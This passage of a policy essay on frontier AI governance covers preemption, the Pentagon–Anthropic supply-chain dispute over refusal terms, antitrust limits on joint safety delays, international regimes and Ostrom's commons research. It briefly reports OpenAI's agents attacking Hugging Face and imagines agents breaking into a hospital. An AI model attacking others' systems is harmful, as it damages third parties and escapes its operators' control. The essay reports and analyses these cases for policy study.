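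The result under the floor is less obvious. The FRONTIER Act requires annual audits, which Utah's bill did not. It also covers developers with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years if they spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and Utah's main duties would not have applied to such a company. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find Utah's weaker and set it aside. Residents would lose little, because the companies would have to meet the stricter federal rules. But if a court compared them clause by clause, it might keep some of Utah's duties. Trahan's outline, as reported, leaves open who would make the comparison.

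A White House letter helped defeat HB 286 without any federal preemption. After a state House committee approved the bill without dissent, the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. A federal floor would protect a state law in court, but it wouldn't stop the White House from pressing legislators to drop a bill. Fiefia defied Trump's officials and still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

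### One national rulebook

Ostrom's eighth principle, nesting, offers the best argument for federal rules, because a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would affect more than one state. A California rule also applies in practice to customers in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Even Fiefia said at the December panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online.

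However, a federal rule can improve on a state one only if it exists and works. Congress has debated preemption since 2025 without passing any safety duties for frontier developers, while three states have passed them. Rep. Lori Trahan's office responds to this concern in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), arguing that letting state attorneys general also enforce the federal rules would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". That would help if a federal official neglected the rules, but not if Congress wrote weak ones, because every enforcer would be applying the same text.

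Companies talk more about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the same panel that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. He also said that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. If companies really can't obey two such laws at once, Congress should resolve the conflict.

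CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and no independent estimate supports it. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures cover AI legislation in general, so they are a poor measure of regulation on frontier safety, where only three state laws exist and small businesses are exempt from most duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison, finds that state and international frameworks for frontier AI take similar approaches but differ in scope, for example in which companies they cover. These differences make more work for large developers' lawyers, but that is hardly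 a reason to go without the rules.

### Experiments in the states

Butler and Fiefia both call the states laboratories of democracy, an old phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy while others watch. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this idea because it builds on California's law. The federal bill's definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and the bill would correct a weakness in the state law by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model even if nobody was hurt.

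State experiments can show whether companies meet a 72-hour deadline, whether auditors get the records they need, and which definitions lawyers can evade. A national legislature needs to know these things before it fixes a rule for everyone. The usual objection is that a state can't experiment on itself alone, and this does limit what the experiments can teach about catastrophes. A developer that sells nationwide usually follows one policy everywhere, so if California's rule made models safer, they would be safer in Nevada too, and comparing the two states wouldn't reveal the rule's effect.

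Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." Over time, more states will have laws to defend, and more companies will have built their procedures around those laws. This is a good argument for passing federal rules soon, but it doesn't show that those rules should bar states from setting stricter ones.

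A floor suits frontier AI better for now, because nobody knows which safeguards will work and a ceiling would keep states from trying anything stricter than Congress's first attempt. But a floor leaves companies with several sets of rules, and it can be hard to tell whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. If a state required developers to publish in full the risk reports that federal law lets them redact, the public would learn more, but so might people trying to steal a model's weights. Judges would have to decide whether that law was more protective, and Congress should at least tell them how.

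If Congress insists on a ceiling, it could let each state duty lapse only once the matching federal duty is in force. Illinois's audits, for example, would continue until licensed federal auditors had started work. This would answer Carson's objection about timing while keeping a national standard.

Neither a ceiling nor a floor would settle every dispute. Section 9 keeps "generally applicable" state laws, which probably include the nuisance law under which California sued OpenAI in November. But Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, warns that courts have given little guidance on what the phrase means for AI. Settling its meaning may take years of lawsuits.

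### The government as a customer

A government that can't or won't legislate may still override a company's rules through what it buys. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. They later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

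In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The Defense Department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. The designation that went before the appeals court in Washington does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

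The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Lin's ruling was still in effect then, but the department could go on excluding Claude under the other designation. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

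The appeals judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions about motive. They held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, the department had reason to fear the company might alter the model to refuse work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

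A serious democratic argument supports the department's position. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts supervise it, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders also need to know before an operation starts that their software won't refuse an order halfway through.

On the other side, an "all lawful purposes" term protects people only as well as the law does, and Congress hasn't banned fully autonomous weapons. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is likely to make mistakes. The people who would be under surveillance take no part in the contract talks, so the supplier's terms may be their only protection until a court or Congress acts. Suppliers refuse work for many reasons, and the law doesn't usually treat them as dangerous for doing so.

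The department was entitled to stop buying Claude. Labelling the supplier a security risk is harder to justify, because the label also restricts what other companies may use in their defence work. It also discourages developers from stating their limits openly, since a company that does so may lose business to one that has no limits or keeps quiet about them. A contract could have dealt with much of the court's worry by forbidding Anthropic to change the model during its term without the department's consent.

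Anthropic's terms aren't a lasting solution either, because the department can do the same things with a rival's model if the rival accepts the conditions Anthropic refused. Congress is better placed to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because its limits would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. In May 2026, however, the administration was weighing an executive order that could restrict companies' efforts to block government use of their models, according to the National Law Review article.

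### When rivals need permission to slow down

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model from earlier sections, and its two closest rivals find that their next models could help a novice build a weapon. Each is willing to delay its release by three months for better safeguards if the other two do the same. If they sign an agreement to delay, they risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output, and a joint delay can look like one because it keeps products off the market.

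Good intentions do little to protect a private body's rules from being overturned in court. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that this argument should be made to Congress.

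Competition law is strict about agreements between competitors because customers have no part in making them. Three leading developers might agree to wait for safety reasons and also use the time to keep a smaller company from catching up. Their discussions about safeguards might also lead to discussions about prices. Protecting people who had no say in such an agreement is one of the better reasons for a higher authority to override a rule made below it.

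A developer that delays its own model without consulting anyone takes little legal risk. The competitor clauses in company safety frameworks are a harder case. If two rival companies each publish a promise to delay as long as their competitors do, they may reach something close to an agreement without meeting. A court would have to decide whether they had made a deal or only responded to each other's public policies.

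The existing exemptions mostly cover information sharing. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the June draft would have extended it to 2035. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The text on GovInfo borrows its definition of the antitrust laws from the 2015 act, so the senators may intend a similar exemption. Either measure could help developers warn each other about a new jailbreak, but probably wouldn't protect an agreement to hold back a model.

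Companies can also ask the Justice Department's antitrust division to review a plan in advance. The division responds with a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would reassure the three developers about the division itself, but a customer or a smaller rival could still sue them. Companies also have less general guidance than before, because in December 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

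The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they take part in a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the government usually wants such agreements to increase supply, so using one to delay a product would stretch its purpose. EU law is more flexible in principle. It can exempt an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary. The three developers would have to show that a safer model later was worth more to consumers than a riskier one now.

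The FRONTIER Act would make an agreement unnecessary in an emergency by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. The secretary could send separate orders to all three developers, so none would fall behind the others by obeying. The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day. In the earlier worked example, delay cost the firm $3 billion in business, and fines for a single continuing violation would take 300 days to reach that amount. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably worry executives more.

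But the power applies only when the danger is present or impending, so it would not help developers who wanted to slow down because they expected trouble from models they had not yet trained. Congress would need to pass an exemption for that. To limit the risk to customers, the exemption could expire after a few months, require a government official to attend every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices, and let smaller developers join on the same terms.

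## How international rules reach companies without a world regulator

A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would have no force outside the United States. Neither the Secretary of Commerce nor any international body could stop a developer in Paris or Hangzhou from releasing a similar model at home.

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would get "something less elegant", with several institutions each doing part of the work. That forecast has held up well. Rules from abroad do affect frontier developers, but mostly indirectly.

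### The regime complex for AI

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources. A seed could fall under separate rules on farming, biodiversity and patents, set by bodies that had no authority over one another. In 2011, Robert Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change, placing regime complexes between a single integrated institution and a set of unconnected ones. Chesterman notes that scholars have since debated whether a regime complex must by definition lack a hierarchy.

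A regime complex is not necessarily polycentric. Two international bodies that publish AI principles without reading each other's work belong to the same regime complex, but their governance is polycentric only if they adjust to each other. Polycentric governance also includes companies, cities and US states, while research on regime complexes mostly concerns institutions that cross borders.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the concept of a regime complex fits commercial AI but not strategic rivalry. On this view, NATO's and China's military AI programmes aren't overlapping efforts to govern a shared problem, because each side pursues aims that exclude the other's. The distinction works for weapons programmes but less well for frontier models, which can have both commercial and military uses. Anthropic sold Claude to offices and to the US Defense Department, and its conditions on how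 customers could use the model led to a national security dispute.

In 2023, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists had paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging global rules. Jonas Tallberg, Johannes Geith and Magnus Lundgren then counted AI governance institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey, Bougault and colleagues in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), the three coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

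Geith's conference paper *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* describes a similar method. It maps institutions from 2015 to 2024 on four dimensions, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely they overlap (density) and whether some have authority over others (hierarchy).

These findings matter to a developer that has to decide which rules to follow. Without a hierarchy, no international body can tell it which of two conflicting standards takes priority. With a weak division of labour, many bodies may repeat one task while nobody does another. For example, a hundred institutions could publish principles while none inspects laboratories. The concentration in Europe is also a problem because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. However, counting institutions doesn't show how much each one matters, because an advisory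 committee counts the same as a regulator that can impose fines.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that companies and civil society take part in many international discussions of AI, but states still set the agenda, decide the text and determine how to carry it out. If so, most international rules must pass through a government before they reach a company.

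### Pledges that companies sign

Companies can also make promises to governments directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

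Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit. The governments took up the practice, set a deadline and persuaded other companies to join. Most of the twelve frameworks that Williams and Freund counted appeared after Seoul, several of them within weeks of the Paris deadline. The timing suggests that the pledge made a difference, though some companies would probably have written a framework anyway. California's SB 53 then turned the practice into state law, little more than two years after one company adopted it as its own rule in 2023.

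The pledge had no penalties, and each company chose its own thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models soon competed with American ones, did not sign. The governments behind the summits also lost interest in checking the results. Chesterman recounts that the Paris organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the meeting's title, and that many attendees described it as closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. When India hosted, it emphasised AI's effects and how countries share the benefits.

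In the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international human rights law by 2030, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. Far more governments agreed to the compact than took part in Seoul, but this time companies made no commitments.

### Laws with effects abroad

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the American company told the EU's AI Office about it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident might not have covered the attack. The EU law gave OpenAI a regulator to report to, but the report doesn't prove that the law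 compelled it, because OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly.

Laws can also affect people in countries where they don't apply. If a company has to change its product for Europe, it may find it cheaper to make the same change everywhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI internationally, lists relying on one country's or region's law as one of five approaches. Governments could also apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing institutions, model new institutions on existing ones, or invent a new kind of institution. The review focuses on new institutions and collects 49 proposals for them, but it warns that trends in world politics have often pushed states towards extending what they already have.

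The strength of the Brussels effect probably depends on the kind of duty. Suppose the developer of Heron, a fictional model, tests it for knowledge of weapons before selling it in France. People in Kenya benefit from the same test, because the developer trained only one model. But the developer can run a classifier that blocks dangerous questions only for European users, and it can delay the European release while selling Heron everywhere else. EU law is therefore likely to have more influence abroad on testing and documentation than on safeguards or release dates.

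Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), considers it shortsighted to rely only on domestic rules. She argues that capitalism drives the major AI companies to "exploit and experiment on vulnerable populations in permissive regulatory environments". Her claim covers more than the safety of frontier models, but it identifies a real gap, since no EU regulator has a duty to make Heron safe in Kenya.

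The United States influences foreign developers more bluntly, by restricting exports of the advanced chips they need for training. Foreign companies and users have no vote on these controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended them to the weights of some closed models. Chesterman reports that the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips.

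### Shared tests and standards

Governments can also agree on how to test models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. An international network of these institutes started work in November 2024. That month, the British and American institutes published results from a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before release. A joint test saves the developer from preparing twice for similar questions and lets each government check the other's methods.

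Anthropic gave the institutes access voluntarily, and neither could have blocked the release. Their tests can't certify that a model is safe, as the British institute has acknowledged. Scholefield and colleagues explain that rewording a prompt can change a result significantly, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can't answer dangerous biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them won't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Two governments could therefore agree on every test score but disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

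Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would let the network of institutes pause the development of a model if its risks were unacceptable. The treaty would cover models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. The proposals they reviewed set that threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, so governments would have a lot to negotiate. The institutes' future is also uncertain. The British and American institutes, the most prominent, both changed their names within two years of the first AI safety summit in 2023.

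Private standards can reach companies without any agreement between governments. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a partner body published a standard on how organisations should manage AI systems. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. ISO can't order anyone to follow a standard, but business customers often ask suppliers for such certificates. Legislatures can also write a standard into law. Faveri and colleagues count this as a form of "regulatory interoperability", their term for intentional overlap and consistency between rules. If five countries adopt the same standard, a developer faces one requirement in all five, even without a treaty.

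This gives the people who write standards considerable influence. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that governments, companies and civil society groups from poorer countries need better access to standards bodies, both to make the standards more legitimate and to reflect different needs. The content of the standards matters too, because ISO's management standard can show that a company has orderly procedures for handling risk, but the company may still accept too much risk.

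The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, took a lighter approach in October 2023, when it published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, so readers can compare their answers, although these are self-reported.

### Treaties

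A treaty is the slowest route. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. A government that signs must still ratify the convention, and then either pass new laws or decide that its existing ones are enough. Companies have duties only under those national laws.

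The convention applies to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Two countries could therefore both comply with the treaty and still treat the same developer differently. The convention doesn't cover national defence, so it couldn't have settled the argument over Claude and autonomous weapons.

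The European Commission plans to implement the convention through the AI Act, so a developer already complying with the Act should notice little change. The convention could matter more in countries that have no such law, or where the next government wants to repeal one. Repeal might then break an international promise as well as reverse a domestic policy, which makes a weak rule more durable without making it stronger.

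### Rival centres

China wants to build a different institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in July 2025. Any sovereign state could join, and the organisation would focus on helping poorer countries gain access to AI. By June 2026, it had a statement of purpose but no budget or voting rules.

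Guey and colleagues compare this design with fourteen other institutions and agreements. They score each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on how much it emphasises each of several principles. They add the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtract those for rights and safety. A positive total indicates an emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative total an emphasis on rights and safety. They also give one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows eight of the fifteen.

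| Institution or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Seoul summit | A selected group | −0.5 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
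| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | One region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be almost alone in being open to everyone and putting development first. Only China's own 2023 statement on AI governance shares that position. They see WAICO as the first organisation designed to anchor a second centre of power in AI governance.

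The formula somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It adds three principles but subtracts only two, so scores can run from −2 to +3, and an institution that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of zero. UNESCO, which is also open to all states, scores +1, while the 2023 Chinese statement scores +1.5. WAICO's corner of the map looks empty only if the boundary falls between those two scores. The authors, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reply that UNESCO bases its work on human rights. They also acknowledge that others might score the documents differently and that they haven't formally tested whether two coders would agree.

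Their observation about development is more convincing. None of the eight Western or like-minded institutions in the study made development a central goal, while six of the other seven did. A country with no frontier developer may care more about getting access to AI than about an American company's thresholds for automated research. WAICO might help such countries reach a common position, which Guey and colleagues consider its most likely role. It would then affect companies mainly through what its members demanded as customers or proposed at the UN.

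The UN has set up two bodies of its own, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, which met for the first time in July 2026. They are modest because, according to Chesterman, who worked for the UN's AI advisory body, member states had no appetite for ambitious institutions in 2024 "and even less money".

Many proposals for a scientific panel on AI are modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments without telling them what to do. The Institute for Law & AI reports two doubts about copying it. The climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and climate scientists have rich data, while researchers who study digital technology often can't get data from companies. Access to data is the more serious problem for frontier AI. METR saw Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic let it,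 and a UN panel would need the same permission.

The two governments with the most influence over frontier developers also began talks on AI. Axios reported that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

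An incident channel is useful only if the governments know about incidents. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, no general federal law would require the developer to tell the federal government. The developer might have to tell the AI Office in Brussels or an emergency agency in California, so the White House could learn of the incident after officials who have no part in the channel. Federal scrutiny of new models before release is also voluntary, as Chesterman points out. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents would therefore make the channel more useful, although the bill's sponsors wrote it before the dialogue existed.

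### Design and power

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks governments can shape this fragmented order without first replacing it. In his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), he argues that the future of AI depends on human choices, and that governance has to adapt as the technology, the law and politics change. He adds in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that governance can be effective without a single worldwide treaty.

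Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, describes the dispute over fragmented governance. Critics say it produces conflicting rules, lets powerful actors pick the forum that suits them and widens inequality between states. Maas sides with those who think a polycentric order makes it possible to try several responses at once, is harder for a single interest to capture and leaves room for ideas from less powerful countries.

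He suggests five steps for improving such an order. The first three are to examine where a proposed regime comes from and whether it is politically viable, map the institutions that already exist, and track whether they are drifting apart or coming together. The last two are to assess how effective and legitimate the result is, and to look for ways to make the system more effective, resilient and coherent. Applying this method to incident reporting would quickly show that officials in Brussels, in California and in the US–China channel may each learn of different incidents at different times. The governments could fix much of that with a common reporting form and an agreement to share reports, without creating a new organisation.

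Maas also mentions a case in which rules kept up with technology. The United States revised its official threshold for a "supercomputer" six times in about a decade, raising it more than 400-fold, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2001. The thresholds for training computation in today's AI laws will need similar revision. But while one government set the supercomputer threshold, the EU, California, New York and Illinois would each have to revise their own AI thresholds and might choose different numbers.

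In his review of the book, Chesterman objects that institutional design can't be separated from the distribution of power. He found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book, but not one mention of an architect. States and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman also thinks it usually takes a crisis to create major international institutions, as the UN followed the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

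Rayón-Viña similarly argues that Maas says too little about who gains and loses from each reform, or why those who benefit from secrecy and speed would agree to restrain themselves.

Chesterman better explains why some rules carry more force than others. OpenAI wants to sell in Europe, so it has to take the AI Office seriously, while the safety institutes can test only what developers let them see. But power alone doesn't explain what the rules contain. For example, the risk tiers in OpenAI's compliance document probably come from a choice by the drafters of the EU Code. In Seoul, governments got companies to promise a specific document by a specific date, which gave outsiders something to check.

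Governments with small markets could gain some of Europe's influence by acting together. If twenty of them agreed to buy only models that had passed the same tests, a developer would have to consider whether skipping the tests was worth losing all twenty customers. Each government could write that condition into its own purchasing rules without waiting for a treaty or a new organisation.

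## What fisheries, irrigation and older industries show about rules without support from above

No international body enforces a frontier developer's safety framework, and in most countries no government does either. Farmers and fishers have written their own rules for centuries, some with a government's help, some without it and some against its wishes. More recently, chemical and nuclear companies have tried to write their own rules too. These cases offer some evidence on whether such rules last without support from a higher authority.

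### How Ostrom sorted her cases

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) classifies fourteen cases, some of which combine several sites, as robust, fragile or failed. Robust institutions have lasted, and their users have changed the rules over time through procedures they had already agreed on. Fragile institutions still work, but Ostrom doubts they will survive without changes. In failed cases, users fight without reaching a settlement, ruin the resource, or crowd it until nobody earns much from it.

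Ostrom then checks each case against her eight design principles. The six robust entries meet every principle that applies to them, apart from two long lapses in one case, while no failed entry clearly meets more than three. She derived the principles from five of the robust entries, so their fit is weak evidence for the principles, and the other nine entries are a fairer test. She calls her list speculative and does not claim that the principles are necessary.

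### Valencia's water court

Ostrom classifies Valencia's irrigation system as robust. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals met to approve written rules, some of which were already old. When water is short, as it usually is, each farm gets its turn in a fixed order along the canal. A farmer may then take as much water as the crops need but may not waste any. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most.

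The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called a syndic, who must farm land the canal serves. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They question the parties without lawyers and rule at once. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

Monitoring takes little effort because the next farmer in line is already waiting by the canal. Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimates that its roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The records show about 200 illegal takings a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if guards missed three thefts for each one they caught, the rate would be 3.2%. Most fines were a few pennies, so a farmer who cheated once in a desperate week had little reason to resent the guards.

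In Ostrom's oldest cases, no outside authority helped enforce the rules day to day. But governments generally left Valencia's farmers free to run their canals, so that case shows only that users can manage without a government's help when they have its permission.

### A fishery without federal recognition

The inshore fishers of one village in Nova Scotia had no such permission. Ostrom describes them using a study by the researcher Anthony Davis, who called the village Port Lameron Harbour. The 99 fishers had 52 boats and claimed an area stretching about 25 kilometres out to sea. They divided it into zones by type of equipment, partly because nets and lines can tangle. It is also much easier to see what equipment a boat is using than to count its catch.

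The villagers enforced these rules well. In 1975, four captains used federal subsidies to buy large nets that got in the way of other boats. By 1980, opposition in the harbour had led all four to get rid of them. An outsider who set his gear across a local man's line apologised after other fishers backed the local man's complaint over the radio and implicitly threatened to cut the outsider's gear.

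Canada's fisheries department treated the whole eastern coast as open to everyone and wanted uniform rules for it, so the villagers couldn't ask officials to keep outsiders away. Many fishers along the coast feared future limits and took out licences they didn't need. In Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although by one estimate only about 11,000 people were fishing. Officials then froze the number of licences for herring nets without warning, and Port Lameron fishers who used such nets to catch bait risked losing them. Officials backed down after protests along the coast.

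Ostrom classes the fishery as fragile. It clearly fails two principles, recognition and nesting, and gives its users only a weak say in changing the rules. She expected it to deteriorate if federal policy stayed the same. But she did not want the government to withdraw, because she thought only a large agency could limit access to the separate deep-sea fishery. Federal control of deep-sea fishing did not prevent the collapse of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland, and Canada had to close that fishery in 1992.

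### Help from California's courts

In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, companies and landowners around Los Angeles pumped groundwater faster than rain replaced it. The law on water rights was so uncertain that lawyers advised clients to pump what they needed and defend it in court later. Seawater began to seep into wells near the coast. Ostrom classes the Raymond, West and Central basins as failures during this period but as robust after their users reorganised.

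Pasadena, the largest user of the Raymond Basin, sued 31 other producers in 1937 after failing to negotiate a voluntary cut. A state agency investigated for the court and reported in 1943 that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, about a third more than the 21,900 the basin could sustain. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land with a foot of water.)

The lawsuit also meant that if talks failed, a judge would impose cuts, whereas before everyone would have gone on pumping. Nobody could predict who would lose most from the judge's cuts. Within six months, all but two of the parties had agreed to cut their pumping in proportion. In December 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone and appointed a state agency to monitor it. The users paid two thirds of the monitoring costs and the state paid the rest.

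The West Basin had about 500 parties and took longer, but its users could copy Raymond's formula. They set up an association that paid for technical studies and shared the results with every member. Central Basin users learned from both and settled at a lower cost. In all three basins, users negotiated the terms themselves. The state supplied information, courts that could bind those who refused to sign, and laws that let users create public districts with the power to tax pumping. Ostrom strongly doubts that they could have succeeded without the state's technical services.

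In the Mojave Desert, a water agency under the same state law failed after it treated a huge area as one basin and sued to settle everyone's rights at once, while users still disagreed about whether some areas had a shortage. Courts and helpful laws were not enough without prior agreement among users.

### Ninety-one later studies

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles directly or indirectly. Two raters scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score counted when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

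The reviewers also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether users had managed the resource successfully. Many cases lacked some of this information, so the number of cases varies between comparisons. The table shows success rates calculated from their counts for eight conditions.

| Condition | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
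| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
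| Several nested layers | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Of the conditions the reviewers tested, the two that concern higher levels, recognition and nesting, had the weakest correlations with success, and accountable monitors had the strongest. One of the studies they cite compared two forests in Nepal. In one, villagers hired and paid the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. For AI, the comparison suggests that it matters whom an auditor answers to, as well as whether there is an auditor.

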